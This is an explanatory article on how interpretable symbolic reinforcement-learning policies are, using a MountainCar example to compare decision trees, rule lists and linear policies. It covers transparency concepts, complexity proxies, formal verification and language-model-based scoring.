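# How interpretable is a symbolic policy? Judging clarity, modularity and simulatability for different readers and tasks

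## Symbolic policies and the ways a reader can understand one

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. At each step the agent observes a state, a list of numbers or facts that describe its situation, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward. The policy is the procedure that picks the action, and its return is the total reward it collects over one episode. *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohan, Zhang and Lindauer, 2023) gives the usual formal definition, in which a policy maps each state to a probability distribution over actions and a deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action.

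MountainCar, a standard test problem, is a small example with all these parts. A car starts near the bottom of a valley and has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill. In *Mountain Car*, the version in the widely used environment library Gymnasium, the state consists of the car's position, from −1.2 to 0.6, and its velocity, from −0.07 to 0.07. The agent can push left, push right or not push. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the episode ends when the car reaches position 0.5 or after 200 steps, so a car that needs 120 steps gets a return of −120. The engine changes the velocity by 0.001 per step, while gravity can change it by up to 0.0025. The car therefore cannot drive straight up the hill and has to rock back and forth until it has enough speed.

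In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network whose weights mean little to a human reader. A symbolic policy is written in explicit symbols, as a tree, a set of rules, a program or a formula. Researchers often treat such policies as interpretable because of their form. In *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*, Michel–Delétie and Sarker (2024) write that symbolic systems don't have the lack of transparency for which people criticise neural models. They also note that researchers generally assess the interpretability of their own systems, and that there is little agreement on what "interpretability" means.

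### The main symbolic forms

The table gives six common forms of symbolic policy, each with a toy example for MountainCar. The logical rules use predicates, which are named conditions that are true or false of a state.

| Form | How it picks an action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Tests on the state lead down branches to a leaf, which holds the action | Velocity below 0? Yes: push left. No: push right. |
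| Rule list | The first rule whose condition holds decides | If position is below −1.1, push right; else if velocity is below 0, push left; else push right. |
| Program | Code with branches, loops and sequences runs and returns actions | Repeat: push right until the car stops, then push left until it stops. |
| Logical rules | A clause yields its action when all its predicates are true | push(right) ← moves(car, right) |
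| Formula | Arithmetic on the state gives the action, or a score for each action | Push = sign of velocity |
| Finite-state machine | The current mode fixes the action, and events switch the mode | Mode L pushes left, mode R pushes right; switch when the velocity changes sign. |

All six lines describe nearly the same behaviour, so the choice between them depends largely on the reader. The forms also overlap. Some rules are fuzzy, meaning that a state can partly satisfy a condition, and some trees have leaves that hold estimated action values instead of actions.

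*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) counts 88 works that build interpretable policies. Decision trees are the most common form, with 27 works, and equations the least common, with six. Researchers learn a readable policy directly in 54 of the works and fit a surrogate, a readable stand-in for an opaque policy, in the other 34.

### How a network becomes a tree

Researchers usually build a surrogate by distillation, which means fitting a simpler symbolic policy (the student) to imitate the actions of a trained neural network (the expert). Much of this work builds on DAgger (dataset aggregation), an algorithm from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010).

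1. The expert acts in the environment. Each state it visits goes into a dataset, labelled with the action the expert chose there.
2. An ordinary learning algorithm fits the student to this dataset, so that the student reproduces the expert's action from the state.
3. The student acts. Its mistakes take it to states that the expert would not have reached, and the expert labels these states too.
4. The new examples join the old ones, the algorithm fits a new student to the whole collection, and the process returns to step 3. After a fixed number of rounds the designer keeps the student that does best in validation.

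Step 3 is needed because a policy's actions determine which states it sees next. A student that has learned only from the expert's own states has no guidance once it strays, so one mistake leads to others. Ross and colleagues explain that if the student errs with probability ε on the expert's states, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over an episode of T steps. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the worst-case bound is 100 mistakes, compared with the one expected if mistakes did not lead to others. With DAgger, the bound grows only in proportion to T, provided that the expert can recover quickly from the student's errors.

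Some mistakes lose more reward than others. In cart-pole, another test problem, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and one wrong push at the wrong moment loses all later reward. To account for this, *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduces VIPER, an algorithm that weights each state by the expert's expected return from that state minus its expected return after the worst available action. VIPER resamples the dataset by these weights before it fits each tree. The resulting trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes, were about a tenth the size of DAgger's, and achieved perfect reward on cart-pole, on a toy version of Pong and on Atari Pong with a symbolic description of the screen.

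Bastani and colleagues also construct a small decision problem in which fidelity, the share of states where a distilled policy (the student) picks the same action as the original (the expert), is a poor guide to performance. One student agrees with the expert in almost every state it visits but collects no reward, while another disagrees in a substantial share of its states and collects nearly the maximum. A report on a distilled policy should therefore give both its fidelity and how well it performs.

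A distilled tree performs poorly if it approximates the expert poorly, as *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees, though much smaller than DAgger's, still don't achieve the best available trade-off between size and performance. Some of a distilled tree's size may therefore come from the fitting procedure rather than the difficulty of the task.

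It also matters whether the tree then replaces the network. If it does, the tree is the policy the agent follows, so a reader can study that policy directly. If the network still controls the agent, the tree only describes the agent's policy, and the description is wrong wherever the tree and the network disagree.

### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

Most of this literature uses the vocabulary of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) to describe how people understand a model. Lipton distinguishes three kinds of transparency, according to whether a person understands the whole model, its parts or the way it was trained.

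A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take its input and parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation to the output. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when a node in a medical tree stands for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". This requires meaningful inputs, so a model with anonymous or heavily engineered features is not decomposable, however short it is. Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning algorithm. For example, one can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, but nobody can prove this for modern deep networks.

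Lipton notes that a tree's simulatability can be judged by its total number of nodes or by the length of the path from root to leaf, which may be short even in a large tree. A balanced tree of depth 10 has 1,023 tests and 1,024 leaves, yet finding one action takes only ten comparisons. A small neural network for MountainCar, with two inputs, four hidden units and three outputs, has 27 parameters. The network is therefore much shorter to read in full, but finding a single action takes less work with the tree. On this basis, Lipton claims that no model class is intrinsically interpretable, including linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees, and that a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list could be less transparent than a compact network.

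"Reasonable time" is subjective, and a person who works out the answer of a 27-parameter network may have no idea why it came out that way, whereas ten comparisons of named quantities can at least be read as reasons. This is a fair objection, but it concerns decomposability and does not answer the point about size. Size can make symbolic policies harder to interpret too. Saulières describes a machine that learns policies as sets of logical clauses and needs so many of them that its interpretability suffers. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) likewise observes that a very large number of simple rules would prevent a person from calculating the model's decision by thought alone.

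Later authors have not used Lipton's terms consistently. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) both use "algorithmic transparency" for the procedure that leads from input to output, not for the training algorithm, so two authors who both claim algorithmic transparency may mean different things.

A more substantive disagreement is whether simulatability implies the other two kinds, decomposability and algorithmic transparency. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That holds if simulating a model includes understanding what its inputs mean, but not if it only means getting the right output, since a person can multiply three unlabelled numbers by three weights without knowing what any of the numbers stands for. *Learning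 a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) treats simulatability and decomposability as separate quantities. It asks people what a formula's output is to test simulatability, and how the formula behaves as one variable moves through an interval to test decomposability. Someone can answer the first question correctly and the second incorrectly, which is a reason to keep the two properties separate.

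Lipton wrote mainly about supervised learning, where a model makes a single prediction. A policy acts repeatedly, and its actions help determine the next state. A person who can compute every action may still be unable to predict how an episode will unfold, because that also requires understanding how the environment responds.

### Four dimensions of understanding a policy

It helps to separate four properties of a policy. Clarity is how plainly its symbols and operations convey their meaning to a given reader. Modularity is how far a person can understand and change its parts one at a time. It is close to Lipton's decomposability but also covers editing. Simulatability is how well a person can work out, from the policy and a state, which action the agent will take. Traceability means that a person can follow an action back through explicit steps to the inputs that caused it. It resembles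 what later authors call algorithmic transparency.

A policy can easily have one of these properties and lack another. Renaming position and velocity as x1 and x2 leaves the decision tree in the table just as simulatable, but removes most of its clarity, because a newcomer can no longer learn from it that the car should rock. A rule list can consist of plain rules and still have poor modularity. Its third rule applies only where the first two do not, so anyone who edits the first rule also changes when the third takes effect. If five thousand weighted rules vote on every action, a reader can use a log of the vote to trace each action to the rules that counted and the inputs that triggered them, but nobody could predict the outcome in their head.

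Which of these failings matters depends on the job. An accident investigator can use a policy that no one could run by hand, as long as every action can be traced afterwards. An operator who shares the controls with the agent needs to know its next action in advance, and tracing it afterwards helps little. Calling a policy "interpretable" does not specify which of these needs it meets. Lipton advises that any such claim should fix a specific definition, and a claim about a policy would ideally also name the reader and the task. Most policies will then be interpretable to different degrees on different dimensions.

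### A policy of nine numbers

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print a linear policy for MountainCar that is about as small as a useful policy gets. It computes a score for each action from the position p and the velocity v, and takes the action with the highest score:

- push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
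- no push: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.630
- push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

Kohler and colleagues show two versions of the same kind of policy. In one, the program loads the policy from a file and calls a function, so a reader can't see how it decides. In the other, the program spells out the arithmetic above. The second version is fully simulatable, and a reader can fill in the following table with a pocket calculator.

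| Position | Velocity | Push left | No push | Push right | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.01 | −0.22 | −0.30 | 0.52 | right |
| −0.5 | −0.01 | 0.40 | −0.75 | 0.35 | left |
| −0.5 | −0.005 | 0.24 | −0.64 | 0.39 | right |
| −0.5 | 0.069 | −2.04 | 1.03 | 1.00 | none |
| 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.35 | −0.26 | −0.09 | left |

The first two rows suggest that the policy pushes roughly in the direction the car is moving. This is what a car that has to rock out of a valley should do, and it is the most useful thing a person could learn about the policy. But a reader has to infer it from the nine numbers, and could compute the right action for a hundred states without noticing it.

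The remaining rows show how rough the summary is. At position −0.5, the policy switches from pushing right to pushing left at a velocity of about −0.009 rather than zero, so a car drifting slowly left still gets a push to the right. When the car starts from rest, a case the summary doesn't cover, the policy pushes right at every permitted starting position. It chooses "no push" only when the car is moving right at high speed. At position −0.5, this requires a velocity above roughly 0.067, just under the speed limit of 0.07, and the policy never chooses "no push" below about 0.032 anywhere on the track. Someone glancing at the three formulas would be unlikely to guess that one of the three actions is so rare.

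In the last row, the policy pushes left even though the car is close to the flag and moving towards it. Under Gymnasium's equations of motion, the car still reaches the flag, but it takes eight steps instead of the five it would take with steady pushes to the right. The policy loses three points of return, and a reader who checks only the arithmetic would miss the mistake.

Traceability is nominally perfect because every score is a sum of three terms, but the terms of a single score can mislead. In the first row, the winning score of 0.52 consists of 0.38 from the position, 0.08 from the velocity and 0.05 from the constant, which makes the position look like the reason for the push. Yet reversing the velocity reverses the push. The action depends on how the scores compare, so one score can't explain it alone.

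Modularity suffers for the same reason. One could add the same expression to all three formulas and every action would stay the same, so an individual weight has no fixed meaning. One can also use this freedom to make the policy plainer. Subtract the push-right score from all three, solve for the velocity, and over almost the whole track (up to a position of about 0.41) the policy becomes a short rule list:

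- If v is below 0.013 + 0.044p, push left.
- Otherwise, if v is above 0.048 − 0.039p, do not push.
- Otherwise, push right.

This version behaves the same, apart from rounding, and is much clearer. Readers can now see that the threshold for a left push rises towards the right-hand hill, which causes the wasted pushes. So a policy's interpretability depends partly on how it is written.

### Evaluation with and without people

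The MountainCar policy can seem very interpretable or rather hard to interpret, depending on what its reader has to do with it. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) try to address this problem in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They complain that researchers tend to declare a model class interpretable by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it" and then optimise within that class, and they ask whether all models in such a class are equally interpretable. They propose replacing this standard with three kinds of evaluation.

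Application-grounded evaluation has real users do the real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients with the help of a model. It measures whether they do the task better, for example by finding more errors. An important baseline is how much an explanation written by another human would have helped them. This kind of evaluation gives the strongest evidence and is the most expensive.

Human-grounded evaluation uses human subjects but simplifies the task so that lay people can take part. In forward simulation, subjects see the model and an input and have to give the model's output, which directly tests a policy's simulatability. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and have to say what would have to change for the model to produce a different one. The two tasks can differ a good deal in difficulty. For the second row of the table, forward simulation requires working out three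 sums. The counterfactual task is to find how much slower the car would have to move for the push to change direction, which requires setting two formulas equal and solving for v.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a proxy for interpretability, such as the number of leaves in a tree, instead of experiments with people. Kohler and colleagues use running time and program size as proxies. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this approach most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the model class or the proxy, but they also allow it when a method is immature or human experiments would be unethical.

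Their general rule is that the evaluation should match the claim. The nine-number policy is among the simplest anyone could write by parameter count, which would support a claim about size. Subjects with a calculator would probably do well at forward simulation, though this is a guess until someone tests it. An engineer could not learn from either result whether the people who have to approve the policy would notice that it pushes the car away from the flag.

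## Measuring a policy's complexity for what the reader has to do

Which proxy for interpretability makes sense depends on the reader's job. If an operator has to predict the agent's next action, the proxy should measure the work needed to compute a single action. An auditor who has to approve the policy reads all of it, so total size is the natural measure. An engineer may only need a guarantee, for example that a landing craft never fires its engine towards the ground when it is low. She doesn't have to read the policy, so the relevant measure is how long a program called a solver takes to find a proof or a counterexample.

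### Path length, leaf count and distinct features

One can also draw the MountainCar rule list given earlier as a small tree that tests for a position below −1.1 at the root and for a velocity below 0 under it. This tree has two tests, three leaves and two distinct features. One path has one test and the other two have two each, so the longest path has two tests and the average over the leaves is 5/3, or about 1.67.

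The agent reaches some leaves more often than others, though. If the car spends 2% of its steps to the left of −1.1, an operator following the policy makes 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 2 = 1.98 comparisons per action on average. This weighted average is the better estimate of the operator's work, but calculating it requires running the policy.

Leaf count sets only loose limits on path length. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, note that a tree with K leaves has 2K − 1 nodes and a depth of at most K − 1. A balanced tree has the smallest depth, about log₂ K. The longest path in a tree with 64 leaves can therefore contain from 6 to 63 tests.

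Two invented trees show how the measures can give conflicting results. Tree A is balanced, with three tests on every path. Tree B is a chain, like a rule list, in which each test either selects an action or leads to the next test.

| Measure | Tree A (balanced) | Tree B (chain) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 7 | 5 |
| Leaves | 8 | 6 |
| Distinct features | 3 | 5 |
| Longest path | 3 | 5 |
| Average path over leaves | 3 | 3.33 |
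| Average path if B's first test settles 80% of states and the rest spread evenly | 3 | 1.56 |

The auditor has less to read with tree B. An operator who must always know the next action within a few seconds is better off with tree A, because its worst case is shorter and it has only three quantities to watch. If only the typical step matters, tree B is better for the operator too.

None of these counts reflects what a test contains. An oblique tree, whose tests combine several features, can have few nodes and still require the reader to do arithmetic at each one. Kohler and colleagues limited their oblique tests to differences between two features, such as a player's horizontal position minus its previous one, and argue that people can still understand these as distances. On their Atari games, no tree with only single-feature tests came close to the neural network's score, however many nodes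 it had. In *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) think that small oblique trees are probably interpretable for problems with few dimensions, but doubt it for deep trees and high-dimensional problems.

### Running time and file size

Node counts cannot be used to compare a tree with a formula or a network, because a node and a weight are different units. Kohler and colleagues (2025) instead use two measurements that apply to any policy. They use the time the policy takes to compute one action as a proxy for the work a person would do to compute it, and the policy's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it.

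To try this out, they distilled trained networks from a public collection into 15 kinds of policy: linear policies, trees and oblique trees in five sizes each (from 4 to 128 nodes), and small neural networks in four sizes. This produced about 40,000 policies, roughly 35,000 for classic control tasks such as MountainCar, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games with object positions in place of pixels. Some runs used DAgger or its weighted variant, and others used behaviour cloning, which learns only from states the expert visits and gave worse policies than DAgger. The distilled policies almost always matched their experts on classic control, but on average fell short on the robots and the Atari games.

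The essential step is to "unfold" every policy, as Kohler and colleagues call it, by translating it into plain Python that performs one operation at a time, without calling a machine-learning library or operating on whole arrays. The nine-number MountainCar policy, with its arithmetic written out, is an unfolded linear policy. Kohler and colleagues then run each policy for 100 episodes on the same type of processor and record its time per step and its size.

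Without this step, the software can affect the measured time more than the policy does. In the 2024 paper, Kohler and colleagues timed oblique trees with 64 tests. The trees took an average of 79 microseconds per action as Python programs and 236 as objects in scikit-learn, a standard machine-learning library. The neural networks, run in another library, took 466. Moving the trees from Python to scikit-learn about tripled their time, while replacing the scikit-learn trees with networks only about doubled it.

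The 2025 results show the same problem within each class. Before unfolding, policies of one class had nearly the same measurements even when their numbers of parameters differed greatly. This is probably because each library call has fixed overhead, such as checking the format of its input, and array operations handle many weights at once. For a small policy, this overhead can take much longer than computing the decision. Unfolding removes most of it, so an extra test or multiplication changes the measurement.

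After unfolding, trees were faster than networks, but some networks were smaller than trees with a similar number of parameters. This matches Lipton's distinction between reading a whole model and finding one action. A tree's file contains every branch, but finding an action means following only one path, whereas a network does all its sums for every action. So the operator should prefer the tree, while an auditor who goes by length alone may prefer the network.

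The proxies also miss some of what makes a policy easy to read. Replacing s[0] and s[1] with "position" and "velocity" in the nine-number policy adds at least 24 bytes, so the policy counts as harder to read even though it is clearer. Python multiplies by 30.830 about as fast as it checks whether a velocity is negative, but a person takes longer to multiply, so the time measurements probably understate the advantage of simple comparisons over arithmetic.

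Kohler and colleagues validated the proxies by comparing them with earlier user studies, without testing new subjects. Those studies found that people understand trees more easily than models built from equations, and that a tree's size affects how interpretable it is. Running time after unfolding agrees with these findings. File size sometimes favours networks over trees, which Kohler and colleagues take as support for Lipton's point about compact networks. Some agreement was likely, because there were two proxies and two opposed positions to compare them with. The check was more informative about the measurements taken before unfolding, which failed it because they hid the differences between small and large trees.

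The user studies also concerned classifiers, for tasks such as predicting a protein's function or which customers will leave, and no participant had to follow an agent through an episode. In *ReShap* (2026), participants look at selected Atari states and work out by hand which action a readable policy would take, a calculation the processor does in the timing experiment.

A person who supervises an agent may have to consult the policy at every step, so Kohler and colleagues also added up the running time over whole episodes. This did not change the trade-offs they found between interpretability and return, but it can change which of two policies ranks as easier to follow. Suppose one MountainCar policy needs three tests per action and reaches the flag in 120 steps, while another needs two tests per action and takes 200 steps. The first requires 360 tests per episode and the second 400, so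 the first is harder to follow at each step but ranks as easier over the whole episode. The method would need more work to cover programs with loops whose number of repetitions depends on the state, because the length of the unfolded program then changes from step to step.

### Proving a property of a region of states

A formal query checks whether a policy picks any of a given set of actions anywhere in a given region of states. For the nine-number policy, one could check whether it ever pushes left when the position is at least 0.4 and the velocity at least 0.02. A solver would return "satisfiable" and could give position 0.4 and velocity 0.02 as an example. For a left push at a velocity of 0.04 or more, it would return "unsatisfiable", because the threshold for a left push stays just below 0.04 even at the right-hand end of the track. That result proves that the policy doesn't push left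 in any of the infinitely many states in the region.

The difficulty of such a proof depends on the form of the policy. Each leaf of an ordinary decision tree covers a box of states, so we only need to check whether the box of any "push left" leaf overlaps the region. This work grows roughly in proportion to the size of the tree. In a neural network, a ReLU unit outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise, so each unit is either on or off. A network of these units is linear for any fixed on/off pattern, but 32 units allow about 4.3 billion patterns. Solvers can usually rule out most of these without trying them one by one, but this isn't guaranteed.

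Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, turn this difference into a definition. For a given question, they call one class of models more interpretable than another if answering the question about its models belongs to a lower complexity class, under standard assumptions about which complexity classes are harder. Their models take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no output. In the table, "fast" means the time grows at most as a fixed power of the model's size. The other entries name classes of problems with no known fast algorithm, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

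| Question about a decision | Trees and decision diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs change the output? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Are some k of the inputs enough to fix the output? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Are these particular inputs enough to fix it? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many completions give "yes"? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

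The third question is closest to a query over a region, because fixing some inputs and leaving the others free describes a set of states. It is easier to answer for trees and linear models than for networks.

Neither trees nor linear models are easier for every task. Counting the cases that get a "yes" is easy with a tree. If there are n inputs, a leaf that lies d tests deep covers 2ⁿ⁻ᵈ of the possible cases, and the reader adds these up over the "yes" leaves. With a linear model, the reader has to count the combinations of weights that exceed a threshold, which is a version of the knapsack problem. However, the shortest sufficient reason is easier to find with a linear model. The reader ranks the inputs by how strongly they support the output and checks whether the top k suffice. For a tree this problem is NP-complete, although the path to the leaf always gives a sufficient reason that may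 not be the shortest.

The three-leaf MountainCar tree shows that the path is not always the shortest reason for an action. In the middle of the valley with a velocity of 0.01, the tree pushes right because the position is not below −1.1 and the velocity is not below 0. The velocity condition is enough on its own, because the tree also pushes right when the position is below −1.1. A reader who traces the path gets a correct reason that includes an irrelevant condition, and in a large tree it may be difficult to remove all such conditions.

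These are worst-case results, and a particular network may be quick to verify. Barceló and colleagues also point out that the ranking depends on the questions chosen, and they do not claim that their notion of interpretability is definitive. A solver can prove a property of a tree that no one could read because it has thousands of leaves, so the difficulty of verification is a good measure for the engineer with a specific property in mind but a poor one for the auditor.

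Kohler and colleagues tested whether verification time correlates with their two proxies. They generated 500 random queries per environment by sampling regions of states and actions, and reported times only for the unsatisfiable ones, because a proof of safety requires that result. Verification took much longer for networks with longer running times and larger files, a relationship they describe as exponential. They attribute the same exponential law to Barceló and colleagues, whose theorems place problems in complexity classes but do not establish a rate of growth.

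The experiment covered only ReLU networks, because trees need different verification software and their times would not have been comparable. It therefore supports using the proxies to rank networks, but it did not test whether they can compare trees with networks. Random regions may also be easier or harder than the ones an engineer would choose. Kohler and colleagues acknowledge that designing queries to cover all the relevant risks is an open problem.

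### Scoring a program by its explanation

Size, time and verification cost all ignore meaning. Bashir and colleagues try to measure it with language models. Their score, LINT (LLM-based interpretability), rests on the idea that a program is interpretable if someone can explain it in ordinary language well enough for another person to rebuild it. All the roles fall to separate instances of GPT-4:

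1. An explainer receives the program and a description of its programming language. Its instructions are to give a high-level explanation without programming jargon and not to go through the code line by line.
2. A verifier checks the explanation for jargon and keywords. If it finds any, the explainer tries again.
3. A reconstructor receives the explanation and the description of the language, but not the program, and writes five programs. The one that behaves most like the original counts.

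For a set of n programs, the score is

LINT = (1/n) Σ B(π, π′),

where π is an original program, π′ is its reconstruction and B measures how similarly they behave, from 0 to 1. Kohler and colleagues describe the method as using the language model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts a text, but LINT depends only on what the rebuilt program does.

Bashir and colleagues had no human judgments to compare the score with, so they made programs harder to read by inserting lines that do not change what the policy does. They used 20 computer-generated policies for MicroRTS, a simple strategy game in which units gather resources, build and fight. They measured how often the original and the reconstruction chose the same action, how often the two had the same result against ten opponents, and how much the two differed in the units they produced and the resources they gathered.

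| Program compared with the original | Same action | Same result | Difference in units and resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, no lines added | 0.945 | 0.840 | 0.133 |
| Reconstruction, 10 useless lines added | 0.866 | 0.705 | 0.272 |
| Reconstruction, 23 useless lines added | 0.732 | 0.490 | 0.418 |
| Random other policy from the same set | 0.733 | 0.615 | 0.418 |

With 23 useless lines added, the reconstruction was no closer to the original than a policy drawn at random. The scores for ten policies written by people also fell, but less steeply. The share of matching actions dropped from 0.98 to 0.85 after 71 added lines.

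Counting lines would have ranked these versions in the same order, so this experiment alone doesn't show that LINT measures anything beyond length. A second experiment is more persuasive. It used ten short programming problems in C, such as computing factorials or sorting, each with a plain solution and a winning entry from a contest for unreadable code. GPT-4 rebuilt all of the plain programs correctly and none of the contest entries. In the example that Bashir and colleagues print, the plain program takes 13 lines and the unreadable one takes 4, so a line count would have rated the unreadable program as simpler.

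A language model may already know what the program is likely to do. Bashir and colleagues checked for this in MicroRTS by asking GPT-4 to write a good policy for the same map without an explanation. Its best attempts had the same result as the original in only 42% of matches, compared with 84% with the explanation. The explanations carried information in this case, but for a well-known task the model's own knowledge could account for more of the agreement.

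Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found this problem in a related method, where a language model uses explanations to predict the outputs of a text classifier. They chose test cases so that the classifier was wrong in half of them, so a model that always gave the true label would score 0.5. On several datasets, language models scored above 0.7 with no explanation and no examples of the classifier's behaviour, and adding explanations changed their predictions only slightly. Hiding the class names introduced a different flaw, because the best-scoring "explanation" then only revealed which name belonged to which hidden label.

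Poché and colleagues studied classifiers rather than policies, but the same risk applies to policies. Anyone who knows MountainCar can guess that a sensible policy pushes in the direction of motion, and would predict most actions of the nine-number policy without reading it. Among other precautions, Poché and colleagues recommend testing more of the cases in which the classifier is wrong. The equivalent for a policy is to include states where it does something unexpected, such as pushing left just short of the flag.

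The model's knowledge can also differ from the intended reader's. Bashir and colleagues note that GPT-4 may have more knowledge of strategy games than a beginner who wants to learn from the policy, and less knowledge of an unusual programming language than the engineer who designed it. They also advise against optimising policies for a high LINT score, because the explanations might then contain the code in disguised form. Kohler and colleagues object that querying language models is too inefficient for experiments with very many policies.

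### Four metrics for logical rules

Another set of measures applies to policies written as logical rules. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) record the states and actions of a trained agent and use the program ILASP to find the shortest set of rules that fits them. They then compute four metrics, which they present as objective, user-independent measures of explainability.

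The activation rate of an action a is the share of the agent's uses of that action which the rules reproduce:

α(a) = (steps where the agent takes a and the rules yield a) / (steps where the agent takes a).

If the agent picks up a shelf 50 times and the rules yield "load" in 40 of those states, the activation rate is 80%. This measure is close to fidelity, which *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) computes over all states, but the activation rate covers only the states where the agent took the action in question. A rule that yields "load" in every state would score 100%, because the formula doesn't penalize false alarms. ILASP's examples also list the actions that the agent did not take, which discourages such rules.

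One of the test environments is RWARE, a simulated warehouse in which two agents deliver shelves. A typical rule is that the agent should move forward if it is carrying nothing and a shelf ready for delivery is at most one cell to the north. Rules like this are easy to understand, but the activation rate of the rules as a whole rose from around 8% at the start of training to only about 30% by the end, so they don't account for most of what the agents did.

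Feature coverage is the share of the conditions in the rules that use a given feature f:

φ(f) = (conditions that use f) / (all conditions).

Veronese and colleagues list ten rules for one of the warehouse agents. Excluding numerical comparisons, the rules contain 24 conditions. Of these, 10 (42%) are about what the agent is carrying, 8 (33%) are about shelves ready for delivery, 3 (12.5%) are about the other agent, and 3 (12.5%) are about the delivery point. The features that appear most often are not necessarily the ones that matter most, so Veronese and colleagues randomly changed the values in the conditions for one feature at a time and measured how far the activation rate fell. Conditions about the agent's load and the shelves mattered most, and those about the other agent mattered least.

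The remaining two metrics compare rule sets, for example from two agents or two stages of training. Syntactic distance concerns how the rules are written. If B₁ and B₂ are the sets of conditions under which each rule set yields action a, with one entry per rule, then

λ(a) = 1 − |B₁ ∩ B₂| / |B₁ ∪ B₂|.

Semantic distance concerns what the rules do. If A₁(c) and A₂(c) are the sets of conclusions that the two rule sets reach in situation c, then

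δ(c) = 1 − |A₁(c) ∩ A₂(c)| / |A₁(c) ∪ A₂(c)|,

averaged over many situations.

Suppose one MountainCar rule set pushes left if the velocity is below 0, another pushes left if it is below −0.001, and both otherwise push right. They share no rule for pushing left, so the syntactic distance for that action is 1, the maximum. If they choose different actions in one out of ten sampled states, the average semantic distance is only 0.1. Similarly, the semantic distance between the warehouse agents shrank for most actions during training, while the syntactic distance hardly fell, probably because the rules contained different specific values.

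Syntactic distance is the most relevant of the four metrics to reading. An auditor who has approved one version of a policy can use it to estimate how much of the next version is new. But it does not measure how readable either version is, since two identical, unreadable rule sets also have a distance of 0. The activation rate measures how faithful the rules are to the agent, feature coverage measures what they are about, and semantic distance measures how differently two rule sets behave. The length of the rule set bears most directly on readability, and ILASP minimises it before any of the metrics are applied. Veronese and colleagues leave evaluation with users to future work.

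## Choosing the features and predicates the rules are written in

The warehouse rules that Veronese and colleagues extracted are easy to read because their conditions are about loads, shelves and delivery points. A learning program can search for the best combination of such conditions, but someone usually has to supply them first. The choice of conditions largely determines how clear a policy is, but it can also make the policy look simpler than it is, because one word in a rule may stand for a long calculation.

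### How domain knowledge enters a policy

In the easiest case, the state already consists of named quantities, like the position and velocity in MountainCar. If the state is an image, something has to find the objects in it. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) describes SCoBots, which are agents that play Atari games. An object detector turns the screen into a list of objects with properties such as position, size and colour. Hand-written functions then compute relations between the objects, such as distances and velocities, and a decision tree picks the action. In one state of a skiing game, the tree steers right because the signed horizontal distance from the player to the left-hand flag is more than 15 pixels. For these experiments, the object list came from the game's memory instead of the picture, which makes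 detection almost perfect.

In *Symbolic Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng, Sharan and colleagues (2022) train an object detector without labels to separate moving objects from a static background. An evolutionary search then builds arithmetic formulas from the objects' features. They aim to need less expert knowledge than systems in which people define what a "ladder" or a "door" is. This saves labelling, but the detected objects have no names, so someone still has to watch the game and work out which one is the ball. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) applies the same idea to SCoBots, training the components without supervision and using a set of rules as the final policy.

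Logical rules need predicates as well as objects. NUDGE, a system by Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, learns policies as weighted rules. For each game, the designers declare which predicates a rule may use. In GetOut, where the agent has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding an enemy, there are six: an object's type, "close by", "on the left", "on the right", "has the key" and "does not have the key". The learner starts from simple rules, adds one predicate at a time and keeps the rules that best match a trained network. One of the results is

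jump ← close by(agent, enemy).

Some earlier systems invent new predicates while they learn, and nobody knows what these mean. NUDGE avoids this by using only declared predicates, but that limits what its rules can express.

An expert can also supply whole tests. The nine-number MountainCar policy pushes left when the velocity is below 0.013 + 0.044p, where p is the position. A tree that tests one feature at a time has to approximate this sloping boundary with steps. To stay within 0.005 of the boundary between positions −1.2 and 0.41, it needs eight steps, which take seven tests on the position and eight on the velocity, 15 in total. If an expert adds the sloping comparison to the list of candidate tests, the tree needs only that one.

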